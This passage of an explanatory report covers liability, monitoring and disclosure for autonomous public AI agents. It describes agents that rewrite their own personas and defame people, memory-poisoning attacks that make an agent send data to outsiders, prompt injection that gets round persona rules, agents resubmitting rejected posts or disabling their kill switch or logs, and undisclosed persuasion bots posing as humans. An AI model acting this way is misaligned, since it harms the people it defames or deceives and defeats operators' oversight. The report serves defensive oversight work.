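In autumn 2026, the Trump administration argued that existing liability law would do more to keep AI safe than new rules would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts doubt whether current law can do this. One of them, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law".

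Weil's worry applies most clearly to laws that require intent. Negligence law partly addresses it, since a careless operator can be liable for an act nobody intended. But lawsuits put pressure on operators only if victims can find them, prove fault and collect damages, and all three are difficult when the operator is anonymous.

Two proposals were before Congress in October. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they didn't take reasonable steps to limit their models' ability to hack, but it wouldn't help someone whom an agent defamed. Representative Lori Trahan's broader draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so people suing developers wouldn't have to prove fault. Both proposals will have to start again if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing them.

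Delaware is considering a different approach. Officials announced a plan in July to give autonomously run firms their own legal personality, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The plan resembles the A-corp that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib proposed. It might give victims somebody to sue, but only if operators register their agents and the firms have money.

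### An anonymous hobbyist's agent

Suppose an anonymous hobbyist in the US runs an OpenClaw agent that reviews local food. Over three months, the agent edits its persona file, changing itself from a cheerful reviewer into a self-appointed investigative reporter. It then falsely posts that a named baker has a fraud conviction, and she loses a catering contract. She complains in a reply to the post. The agent thanks her for the feedback but leaves the post up, and the hobbyist reads none of this.

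Her best claim is for defamation against the hobbyist. The post contains a false statement of fact about her, other people read it, and she lost work. If the court considers her a private person, she will probably need to prove only negligence. She can point out that the hobbyist let the agent rewrite its own character and post without review, and didn't look at it for three months. The hobbyist can reply that the agent had never accused anyone of a crime before. The change in the agent's persona is relevant to whether the hobbyist was careless, but the statement is still false and the hobbyist is still the operator.

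She complained to the agent. If she had complained to a human employee responsible for the account, the law would normally treat the employer as knowing about it. But a tool can't receive notice on anyone's behalf, so the hobbyist could say the complaint never reached them. She could answer that a reasonable operator reads complaints. If she contacts the hobbyist directly and the post stays up, her case becomes much stronger.

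Her claims against the other parties are weaker. She would have to show that the model developer or framework author was at fault, or that their product was defective under a law that covers lost work. OpenClaw's default rule to ask before posting would help its author's defense. The platform can probably rely on Section 230, because the post came from someone else's agent. In the EU, a platform generally has to act once it knows a post is illegal, or it risks losing its protection from liability. A stranger who fed the agent the false story could be liable for their own statement, but she would have to find out who it was.

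| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| Can the baker sue the agent itself? | Settled: no |
| Does AI authorship alone excuse the hobbyist? | Tribunals in British Columbia and Hamburg have rejected this for companies; it would probably fail here too |
| Must she prove fault to get damages in the US? | Settled for a public accusation of crime like this one |
| Is it negligent to leave a self-editing agent unread for three months? | Conjecture; more likely after a warning |
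| Does a complaint to the agent count as notice to the hobbyist? | Conjecture |
| Does Section 230 protect the hobbyist if the agent made up the claim? | Open; probably not |
| Does Section 230 protect the platform? | Largely settled: yes |
| Are the model developer and framework author liable? | Conjecture; unlikely on these facts |
| Would the new EU directive pay for a damaged reputation? | Settled: no |

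The baker must first find the hobbyist. US courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and request an order requiring the platform to hand over account records. Some courts require substantial evidence before they grant the order. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court held that a plaintiff must have a case strong enough to survive summary judgment before unmasking an anonymous critic. The baker can easily show that she has no conviction. But the time limit for a defamation claim is often only a year or two, and the account records may lead only to a disposable email address.

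## How operators can monitor, correct and stop an agent

A careful operator records how the agent behaved at the start, compares later behaviour with that record, and can stop the agent at any time. None of this needs access to the model's activations, so an operator who pays for a closed model can do it too. Each step misses something, so the operator needs several:

| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
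| Save and hash every version of the persona file | Any edit to the file | Changes in the memory store or the model |
| Make the file read-only, or approve each edit | Self-edits and planted edits | Notes in memory that have the same effect |
| Review new memories | Remarks that have turned into general rules | Notes that do harm only in combination |
| Run fixed test questions every week | A change in average behaviour, whatever its cause | Behaviour that the questions don't provoke |
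| Read a random sample of real posts | Problems that arise only in real threads | Most rare but serious posts |
| Log what produced each post | The cause, after the event | Anything the log leaves out |
| Pause under set conditions | Harm that would otherwise continue | Changes too small to trigger a pause |
| Restore an earlier state | Bad edits and bad notes | Posts people have already read, and changes in the model |

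### Protecting the persona file and the memory store

A scheduled job can check every hour whether the live persona file still matches the approved version by comparing their hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from each file. Changing a single character gives a different hash. *SemaClaw* states that users, other agents and automated processes may all modify SOUL.md. A changed hash doesn't show which of them made the edit, so the operator should save the author and the reason with each version.

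Fraile Navarro's investigation of the Paul case showed that a matching hash doesn't prove that the agent is using the file, so the operator should also check the prompt that the model receives.

The simplest protection is to make the file read-only for the agent. An operator who wants the agent to develop can let it propose edits that the operator approves by hand. *L3M* (2026) describes a version of this in a framework for self-improving agents. Each agent can freely edit its own copy of a persona, but only a human's command can change the shared original. This protects other agents that use the same persona. The agent's own copy still affects what it posts, so the operator of a public account would have to review that copy too.

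*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) proposes a different division for agents that work in companies. The agent's name, role and required procedures change only with approval, so audit records always refer to a stable identity. The agent's instructions and tone can drift freely. That may be fine for an office agent, but much of the harm from a public account comes from its tone, so tone needs limits as well.

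To review an agent's memories, operators read what it has saved since the last check. The most suspicious notes are general rules that don't mention a person, subject or date, like the "Be blunt with readers" that came from Marta's remark about late buses. Some research systems make this review easier. *Emergi-PersonaOS* describes one that keeps fast-changing memories of events separate from the slower-changing persona and verifies persona updates before accepting them. It also describes one that records both when an event happened and when the system saved it.

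Reading notes one at a time can still miss an attack. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example in which two notes are planted in an agent's memory. The first is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is an instruction to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks like a sensible office habit, but together they make the agent send the data to an outsider. Testing the agent with its whole memory loaded is more likely to catch this, if one of the tests includes preparing a financial report.

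### Test questions and real posts

If the operator puts test questions to the live agent, the agent may save them and behave differently afterwards. The operator should instead copy the agent's files, turn off posting, question the copy and then delete it, much as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions.

The questions, the judge model and its instructions should stay the same from week to week, because a stricter judge could make the agent seem ruder even if its behavior hasn't changed. If the provider withdraws the judge model, the operator will need to regrade old replies with the new one, so it is worth saving them all.

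Test questions can also make an agent's persona look more stable than it is. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still answered researchers' direct questions in ways that suited their persona, while their behaviour in open conversation drifted away from it. The operator therefore has to read the agent's real posts too.

A random sample of posts is useful for estimating how common a problem is, but it is likely to miss a single terrible post. If the agent posts 700 times a week and the operator reads 50 of those posts, the operator has about a 7% chance of seeing any particular one. To catch rare problems, the operator has to rely on complaints and automatic alerts, such as for posts that mention both a crime and a person's name.

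### A worked example with 200 replies

Suppose the transport-news agent answers 200 test questions a week, many of them from imaginary rude passengers. At launch, the judge finds a personal attack in 2% of replies, so the operator expects 4 a week. The number will vary by chance even if the agent hasn't changed. If the replies are independent, the probability of at least $k$ attacks is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{200} \binom{200}{i}\, 0.02^i\, 0.98^{200-i}.$$

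This gives about 5% for $k = 8$ and about 0.3% for $k = 11$. An alarm at 8 would sound falsely two or three times a year, and one at 11 about once in eight years. The higher alarm is also much slower to notice a real change:

| True rate of attacks | Expected number | Weeks with 8 or more | Weeks with 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 4 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 4% | 8 | 55% | 18% |
| 6% | 12 | 92% | 66% |

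If the rate doubles, the alarm at 8 will usually sound within two weeks, but the alarm at 11 will take five or six weeks on average. Both are worth using. At 8, the operator reads the offending replies and reruns the test, and at 11, the agent stops posting until somebody investigates. Two consecutive results of 8 or more should also stop it, because chance alone would produce them only about 0.2% of the time.

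Adding up the counts from several weeks helps the operator detect smaller changes. Over four weeks, the operator expects 16 attacks in 800 replies. An alarm set at 28 attacks would go off in about 0.4% of four-week periods if the rate hadn't changed, and in nearly 80% if it had doubled.

The operator needs a more reliable estimate than the 2% from one week of testing. Four attacks in 200 replies are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. If the operator runs the test five times before launch and finds 20 attacks in 1,000 replies, the range narrows to roughly 1.2% to 3.1%.

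### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Many operators would naturally compare this week's result with last week's. This catches a sudden jump but can miss a slow change completely. Suppose that the rate of attacks rises by a quarter of a percentage point each week, which adds half an attack to the expected number:

| Week | Expected attacks | Rise since the week before | Rise since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
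| 0 | 4 | – | – |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.5 | 8 |

Even with no real change, the difference between two weekly counts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2 \times 200 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 2.8,$$

so a rise of 0.5 is invisible. After 16 weeks, the agent attacks people three times as often as it did at launch, and no single week has looked unusual. An average of the previous four weeks is hardly better, because it rises along with the agent and stays only 1.25 attacks behind.

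The baseline should therefore change only when the operator deliberately changes the agent, such as by adopting a new persona or choosing a new model. The operator should record the date and reason and keep the old baseline. An operator who resets the baseline after every alarm is back to comparing each week with the last.

### Reminding the model of its persona

Once the operator has found drift, the easiest remedy is to remind the model how it should behave. Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of about 78 tokens, called A-anchor, made up of two short messages with scripted replies. One message tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the other demonstrates how to answer with a single command. Inserting the reminder once after a long coding session brought nearly all the models back to the standard assistant manner, and the effect did not measurably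 fade during the tests.

A-anchor also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, so it seems to be a general reset rather than a specific fix for drift. On four other kinds of strictly formatted output, it improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but so did a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona. A-anchor's wording would also be wrong for most public agents. Telling Penny that it has no preferences would remove much of its character, and Ding and colleagues didn't test a version written for an agent with opinions.

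Leins and colleagues compared several remedies for agents that are supposed to have a distinctive character. In 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns, four models played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's recent messages on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms, from 0 to 54. Without help, the symptoms mostly disappeared as the conversation went on. The last column below shows how much each remedy slowed this decline once it could take effect:

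| Remedy | When | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona again | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona again | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

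In the best remedy, a separate model compared the student's current ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences about what to correct. None of the remedies stopped the decline completely. Waiting for drift before intervening worked no better overall than a fixed schedule, and usually led to at least as many interventions. Measuring drift was therefore more useful for deciding what to correct than for deciding when to intervene.

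The 87% figure may overstate how well the corrections worked, because the model that wrote them saw the same symptom ratings that the researchers used to measure success and could target those items. Leins and colleagues also tested specific instructions only after drift had occurred, and they call that comparison exploratory.

The students drifted even though the persona was in the system prompt throughout. OpenClaw sends the persona on every turn by default, which should prevent the failure that affected Paul but may not keep the agent's manner steady. Repeating the persona close to the latest message seems to help, but only briefly. Each reminder in this experiment applied to only one reply, and the scores tended to fall again afterwards. A-anchor stayed in the conversation, which may be why its effect lasted.

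Reminders also leave the agent's files unchanged. If the transport agent has a saved rule to be blunt, it reads that rule before every post but gets the message about friendliness only once a week, so the operator needs to delete the rule.

### Written rules on Moltbook

Operators can also add rules to the agent's operating instructions. Four of the thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook differed only in these instructions, which are kept in a file called AGENTS.md. Two had to check each action for accuracy, safety and validity before taking it, and the other two could use their own judgement. One agent in each pair kept its memory, and the other lost it after every session.

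| Rule | Memory | Words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check each action | Kept | 85 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Check each action | Wiped | 93 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Own judgement | Kept | 89 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Own judgement | Wiped | 66 | 5.8 | 5 |
| OpenClaw's default | Default | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |

The checking rule had no consistent effect. With memory, the agent that checked its actions disagreed less than the one that didn't, but without memory it disagreed more. All four agents disagreed less than the default agent. However, the default agent's wake-up command was to follow its persona, while theirs was to follow their operating rules, so the command may explain the difference. Changing the persona file had a much larger effect on post length.

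This is weak evidence because the study had only one agent for each set of rules. It measured style and choice of topics, so it can't show whether written rules prevent harm. A better reason not to rely on written rules is that a well-crafted prompt injection can get round limits in SOUL.md, as *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's code from March, points out. If SOUL.md says "Never post a phone number", the agent can still post one unless the posting program rejects any text that contains a phone number.

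### Provenance records

A provenance record lets the operator work backwards from a post to its cause. To settle a dispute, it has to answer several questions:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Which model wrote the post? | The exact model version and settings for each call |
| What had the model read? | The full prompt, including persona, memories, thread and search results |
| Who gave the instruction? | The verified sender of each message and how it arrived |
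| Who changed the persona or memory? | The text before and after, the time, and the person or session behind the change |
| Who let the post out? | Approvals, rejections and human edits, with the drafts |
| What did the operator know? | Test results, alarms, complaints and the response to each |

The software must record who sent each message, rather than take the sender's name from the message text. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system built for auditing, reports a fault in a tool for helper agents to ask a human for input. Their prompts entered the main agent's input as if the operator had typed them. A log that identified senders from that input would have attributed another program's instructions to the operator.

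Operators need to log the full text of any instructions an agent receives from outside. If the log holds only the address of the Moltbook checklist that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, an investigator who opens that address a month later will see the current version, which Moltbook may have changed since the agent read it.

The operator also has to protect the log from loss and tampering. According to IMDA's case study, OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* adds that the logs are editable. The operator should send them to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. To convince others that the logs haven't been altered, the operator can also give an outside party a hash of each day's log. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents,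 but it would no longer match if the log were changed later.

Logs contain strangers' messages, so the operator should restrict who can read them and eventually delete them. Deleting them after a month would be too soon, because someone may bring a defamation claim a year later.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, set out how such records could help to assign responsibility. They measure a party's causal contribution by comparing two probabilities:

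$$\text{contribution} = P(\text{harm, as things happened}) - P(\text{harm, without the party's decisions}).$$

The second probability is for an otherwise identical history, which nobody can observe. An investigator can approximate it by removing something and running the model again.

The child who asked the transport agent about a lost bus pass got a curt reply. Suppose the investigator replays the logged prompt 100 times and gets 60 curt replies, then removes the line "I am blunt and don't soften criticism" and gets 10 in another 100 replays. The line's contribution is about $0.60 - 0.10 = 0.50$. The log shows that the agent added the line after reviewing its notes, and that the relevant note began with Marta's remark. Without her remark, the agent would not have added the line, so her contribution is also about 0.50.

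That would be an absurd reason to blame Marta, and Hu, Huang and colleagues avoid it with another condition, that a party is responsible only for harms that a reasonably informed person in the same role could have foreseen. Marta couldn't see the agent's memory, but the operator could have read the new rule. Poor records don't excuse an operator either, because the standard covers what they should have known as well as what they knew.

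Replay may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model, and unreliable if a closed model has changed without notice. If hundreds of people each pushed the agent slightly, removing any one person's input from the replay will change almost nothing. Hu, Huang and colleagues also make the shares of responsibility add up to 1 and assign any remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap. This treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, like Zimmerman's pie, but the records are useful even to someone who rejects this part of the theory.

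To show what would have happened without a particular note, a replay also has to run the model again. *L3M* logs an agent's decisions about how to respond to events and reads them back during a replay, which reliably reproduces what happened but can't show the effect of removing a note.

### Approval before posting

Approving every post is the surest way to stop a bad one, if the reviewer pays attention. It suits an account like Truth Terminal, whose operator chose among drafts anyway. For a busier account that writes 700 posts a week, spending 30 seconds on each draft would take almost six hours a week.

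Attention is the harder problem. Singapore's general guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. IMDA gives no figures for how often people approve things without really reading them, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that 14 of the 700 drafts should never go out:

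| Method | Drafts to read | Reading time | Bad posts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive review of everything (catches 95%) | 700 | 5.8 hours | 0.7 |
| Tired review of everything (catches 60%) | 700 | 5.8 hours | 5.6 |
| Filter passes on 70 drafts, including 90% of the bad ones; attentive review | 70 | 35 minutes | 2.0 |

Closely reviewing a few risky drafts can be safer than skimming every draft. Good candidates for careful review are posts that name a private person, accuse someone of something, give medical advice or reply to someone who has asked the agent to stop.

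IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. Read literally, that covers every public post, but IMDA also says that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale. It recommends short, clear approval requests, training reviewers in how agents typically fail, and auditing reviewers regularly. An operator can audit reviewers by adding known bad drafts to the queue, with posting disabled for those drafts, and counting how many they reject.

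The agent must not be able to skip the review. IMDA's case study advises enforcing approval through the system, because the model can bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt. The posting program should hold the account's password and publish only the exact text that a person approved. The operator should also test what the agent does after a rejection, since it might reword the post and resubmit it until someone approves it.

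Operators can require fewer approvals as an agent builds a good record. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from an agent that only makes recommendations to one that acts within set policies under continued monitoring. The paper illustrates the stages with an email agent but doesn't test them. However, a self-editing agent may have earned its good record with a persona it no longer has. After a major edit or a change of model, it should go back to an earlier stage.

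Approval also affects who is responsible for a post. An operator who approved a false accusation can hardly claim that nobody knew what the agent would publish. Some operators may therefore be tempted to skip reviewing posts, which can itself be negligent.

### Pausing, restoring and shutting down

The operator should decide on the conditions for a pause before anything goes wrong, when there is no popular post to defend. For the transport agent, they might be:

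- 11 or more attacks in a weekly test, or 8 or more twice in a row
- one public threat, accusation of a crime or leak of private information
- a persona file whose hash doesn't match the approved version
- a log that stops recording
- two weeks in which nobody has looked at the agent

The last condition makes an operator's neglect a reason to stop the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator left that agent running after the attack on Shambaugh. IMDA's case study advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can run commands or use accounts.

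The kill switch has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can disable its own kill switch or logging "is not contained", according to IMDA's case study. Stopping the scheduler prevents new runs, but a run already in progress may continue, and a copy may be running on another machine. Revoking the account's password or access token stops any run or copy from posting. A pause should also stop the agent from writing to memory, which may otherwise fill up with notes about the crisis.

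Before repairing anything, the operator should save a complete copy of the files and logs, since restoring an old version over them could destroy the evidence. To choose which version to restore after a sudden change, the operator can test saved versions by repeatedly halving the period in question, which finds the responsible week among 16 in four rounds. After gradual drift, last week's copy is a poor choice because it already contains most of the change. There may be no single bad week to find, so the safest version is the last one that clearly passed against the fixed baseline.

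Operators should restore the persona file, memory store and settings to an earlier version together. If they restore only the persona file, a bad rule left in memory may lead the agent to make the same edit again. But restoring everything deletes useful memories, such as a note that someone doesn't want replies, so the operator may need to copy a few back by hand.

Operators need to test a restored agent before it posts. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for persistent agents, tests whether an agent can, after a rollback, address its collaborator by the current agreed name, explain its mission in a sentence, and choose between four plans according to its stable priorities. The last test is useful because an agent might describe its old priorities correctly but act on the newer ones.

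Restoring an agent's files can't undo training or bring back a model that the provider has withdrawn. To restore an agent like Truth Terminal, whose persona is largely in the model's weights, the operator needs a saved copy of the model. Posts remain in other people's screenshots and perhaps in other agents' memories, so the operator still has to publish corrections.

If the agent keeps failing after a restore, or if nobody has time to supervise it, the operator should shut it down for good by revoking its passwords and deleting its scheduled jobs. The operator should keep the logs for as long as someone might bring a claim.

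### What a hobbyist and a large company should do

IMDA's case study distinguishes between personal experiments, internal company use and public-facing agents, and expects stronger safeguards where the risks are higher. Public agents vary a great deal among themselves, so it helps to divide them further:

| Agent | Reasonable precautions |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist's agent with few followers and limited tools | Read-only persona file, saved versions, lasting logs, a weekly look at posts and complaints, a reliable off switch |
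| An agent with a large audience, or one that names people or gives advice | Also weekly tests against a fixed baseline, memory reviews, approval of risky posts, and a second person who can stop it |
| A large company's agent | Also tests before every change of prompt or model, continuous monitoring, staff on call day and night, audits of approvers, and logs that outsiders can inspect |

Reach is only part of the risk, because an agent can harm someone without a large following. MJ Rathbun did so by researching one person and publishing an article. An agent's audience can also grow without any decision by the operator, as Truth Terminal's did, so the precautions should depend on its current audience.

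A weekly test would be far too slow for Grok. According to xAI, the update that led to the posts of July 8, 2025 was active for 16 hours. Millions of people could have seen the posts by the next weekly check. A company of xAI's size has the resources to test a new prompt on provocative threads before releasing it and to monitor the replies continuously afterwards.

Hobbyists have less time to supervise an agent, but they can choose to run one that needs less supervision. An agent that posts ten times a day and can't edit its own persona needs much less than one that argues with strangers around the clock. Someone who can't spend half an hour a week reading their agent's posts should probably not run it in public.

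### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore published IMDA's general framework on January 22, 2026. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. It offers guidance in four areas: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. This is how the January version compares with the routine for a public persona:

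| Routine | Singapore's framework, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Save and protect the persona file | No specific advice |
| Review memories | Names memory poisoning as a common threat |
| Test against a fixed baseline | Repeated testing before and after release, but no fixed baseline |
| Sample posts | Regular audits and automatic detection of unusual behaviour |
| Keep provenance records | Log each step, giving priority to high-risk actions |
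| Approve risky posts | Human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
| Pause and shut down | Halt the agent until a person has reviewed a serious alert; terminate it after a catastrophic failure |
| Restore an earlier state | Mentions fallback solutions, without a procedure |

The framework's guidance on organisation is stronger. It assigns duties to executives, product teams, security staff and users, and advises companies to use contracts to settle obligations with outside suppliers. It also recommends releasing an agent gradually, for instance to experienced users first. A company with a public agent could start by having it reply only to a small group of volunteers, and use those replies to establish the baseline.

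The gaps are mostly due to the kind of agent IMDA had in mind. The agents in its examples update databases, make payments and answer customers, but don't rewrite their own characters. The OpenClaw case study, from May, fills some of the gaps with advice on poisoned memories, lasting logs and off switches. IMDA also updated the framework that month, adding case studies and advice on automation bias and third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

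The January version's only advice on drift is that companies should keep testing to make sure that "model drift or other changes in the environment" don't affect the system. It doesn't say what to compare the results with. A company could follow that advice, compare each week's results with the previous week's, and never notice that its agent had slowly become abusive.

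## What people should be told, and what platforms and laws require

Strangers who talk to a public agent see only its profile and posts. They can learn from a bot label that the account is automated, but they may also want to know who runs it, whether a person checks its posts, who makes money from it, what it remembers about them and how its persona has changed. Platforms and laws require little disclosure beyond the label, and there are reasonable objections to disclosing some of this information.

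### Whether it is automated and who runs it

People who know that software wrote a post can decide how to treat it. They might check its facts, keep a secret to themselves, or stop arguing with software that can keep replying indefinitely.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts didn't disclose that they were AI, and some claimed a false background, such as working as a trauma counsellor. According to Social Media Today, the bots changed people's minds more often than humans did, and users were angry when they learned of the experiment in April 2025. The experiment had no labelled bots for comparison, so it doesn't show whether labels would have made the bots less persuasive. The users' anger is better evidence for labels, because it shows that they cared whether they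 were arguing with a person.

The best objection to disclosure comes from art, since some fiction works because the audience isn't sure what it is looking at. AT Protocol's developer guide has a harmless example, a fortune-telling bot called The Oracle, whose instructions end with "Never break character." A label on the profile would still allow its posts to be mysterious. But the instructions need an exception for when somebody sincerely asks whether it is a person. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI system should disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. A work that fails once people find out it is automated would lose more, but it also depends on deceiving people who never agreed to take part.

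Naming the operator gives people somebody to complain to. The baker whom a hobbyist's agent accused of fraud could complain only to the agent. But operators who publish their legal names may attract harassment, and some have good reasons to use a pseudonym, for example if they satirise their own government. For ordinary complaints, a contact address that a person reads is enough. Whether someone should also verify the operator's identity is a separate question.

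### Who checks its posts and who profits

Readers can easily overestimate a human's part in what an agent posts. A spelling mistake once convinced someone that a human was writing Truth Terminal's posts. Readers of MJ Rathbun's article might have assumed that a person had approved it, which the operator denies.

A disclosure about review is useful only if it is specific. "A person chooses each post from several drafts" would have described Truth Terminal fairly well, and "Nobody reads posts before they appear" would describe many other agents. But outsiders can't check such a statement, and a tired reviewer catches much less than readers might expect, so a promise of review could make people trust the account too much. The disclosure should describe what the reviewer does without suggesting that the posts are correct.

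People most need to know about financial interests when an agent promotes something. Anyone thinking of buying the memecoin GOAT, for example, would have wanted to know that Truth Terminal's wallet and its operator, Andy Ayrey, both came to hold it. X's *Developer Guidelines* require automated accounts that send affiliate links to disclose the commercial relationship, but an operator can also profit without affiliate links.

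Most hobbyists' agents earn nothing, so a compulsory statement about money would usually be clutter. A complete list of an agent's holdings may also be impossible to maintain. For example, strangers kept sending Truth Terminal unsolicited tokens. It seems enough for operators to disclose a financial interest when the agent recommends something that they or the agent would gain from.

### What it remembers and how it has changed

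Unlike ChatGPT's users, people who reply to a public agent usually can't look up and correct what it remembers about them, and they may not realise it has a memory. If they knew, they might not mention an illness or a problem at work.

The operator can disclose what kinds of things the agent saves, how long it keeps them, and how to have a note deleted. The operator should not publish the whole memory store, because that would expose everyone in it. A detailed description of what the agent saves could also help someone plant a note in its memory. Before showing anyone their notes, the operator should check that the request came from the right account.

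The case for disclosing changes of persona is that people tend to keep trusting an agent after the behaviour that earned their trust has changed. People who relied on the running club's agent could have learned from a dated public record that its advice was now much tougher.

One objection to a record of changes is that hardly anyone would read it. A full file history like Strix's would be far too much for a follower. The record should therefore list, in plain language, only the changes that would matter to a regular reader. A person, not the agent, should write it.

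Drift raises a different problem. Nobody can announce a change in advance if nobody decided on it. The operator can still add it after discovering it, with the date when it seems to have started. This is how the record might look for the transport-news agent that turned Marta's remark about late buses into a general rule:

| Date | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | The account starts, with a friendly and factual manner | Operator |
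| March 18 (found April 24) | Replies to everyone become blunter | Nobody; the software turned a note about one reader into a rule |
| April 24 | The account stops posting after a curt reply to a child | Operator |
| April 27 | The account returns with its March 2 persona, without the rule | Operator |

The record doesn't name Marta or reproduce the persona file, whose exact wording might help people manipulate the agent.

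Artists may object that a record like this spoils a character's development, much as a plot summary would. They could say on the profile that the character changes, and publish the details later. But they shouldn't delay telling people that the agent has started to give medical advice, write about private individuals or promote a cryptocurrency.

All this needn't fill the profile. X allows 160 characters for a profile description, and this example uses 128:

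> Automated. Run by Northport Bus Users; complaints to @nbu_help. Posts aren't checked first. Memory, money and changes: see link.

Most people will never follow the link, but a journalist, a worried parent or someone with a complaint can.

### Platform rules

Platforms differ in what they ask for and in how much they rely on operators' honesty. These were the rules of four of them in late 2026:

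| Platform | What operators must do | If they don't | Rule on a changing persona | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Turn on the "Automated" label, name the operator in the profile, link a human-managed account, get approval for AI replies | Loss of access or a ban | Only for apps that act through other people's accounts | X |
| Reddit | Register automated accounts, which then have an [App] label | Restrictions or a ban | None announced | Social Media Today |
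| Instagram | Label a profile as AI-generated if the person it shows isn't real | Less reach | None announced | Android Central |
| Bluesky | Nothing compulsory; a bot self-label is "best practice" | No penalty in the developer guide | None | AT Protocol |

X has the strictest written rules. An automated account may reply only to people who have engaged with it first, may send only one reply per interaction and must stop when someone asks. According to X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, operators also need written approval before they run any bot that replies using AI. The requirements to label the account and name its operator are in the *Developer Guidelines*, not on that page, so someone who read only the *Automation rules* could easily break them.

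X could use the approval process to ask whether an agent can rewrite its own persona, but no rule ends an approval if the persona later changes. The closest rule covers apps that act through their users' accounts, for example by posting on their behalf. If the developer substantially changes the app's purpose or functionality, they must get each user's consent again. This protects the account holders but not the people who read the posts. X also tells developers not to surprise or mislead users, which could cover a sudden change of persona but is too vague for an operator to know what to disclose.

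Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the platform may ask an account to confirm that there is a person behind it if something suggests otherwise, though he expects this to be rare. The check may not reveal much about an agent, because its operator could confirm that they exist and then let the agent keep posting.

On August 31, 2026, Instagram replaced its "AI creator" label with "AI-generated profile". Android Central's *Is it AI?* reports that Instagram made the change because users disliked finding out later that the person on a profile wasn't real. The label depends on who appears to be on the profile, so an agent that writes every word under a cartoon picture may not need one. People who use AI as part of their creative process don't need it either. People whose profiles had the old label can remove the new one if their profile no longer meets the criteria, according to TechRepublic's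 *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. This allows for changes in how a profile looks, but not in how the agent behaves.

On December 2, Instagram extended the penalties to individual posts. It will stop recommending users who don't label realistic AI-generated images and videos, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026). Instagram admits that its detection will make mistakes, and creators can ask for a review. X is also testing automatic labels that show how someone used AI in a post, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). Labels on posts can reveal AI content on an account that a person runs, but they don't identify the operator or record what an agent was like last month.

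### How well labels work on Bluesky

The most detailed account of Bluesky's labels comes from Astral, an AI agent that runs on Claude and posts as astral100. Astral wrote that about 59% of the agents it had tracked used the bot label. It has a label itself and is developing a rival system that would label accounts by their behaviour. It discloses that it therefore has "a direct interest in arguing that labeling isn't enough".

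The figure is hard to interpret, because Astral doesn't give the number of agents or explain how it found them. Bots that pass for people are the least likely to be on its list. Suppose that it tracks 100 agents, 59 of them labelled, and that another 50 unlabelled ones have gone unnoticed. The real share would then be

$$\frac{59}{100 + 50} \approx 39\%.$$

Astral also uses the 59% figure first for agents that have a label, and later for agents that also wait for an invitation and provide value. These can't be the same group, because one of Astral's examples is a labelled account that neither waits for an invitation nor provides value.

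The examples are more useful than the percentage:

| Account | Disclosure | What went wrong, according to Astral |
|---|---|---|
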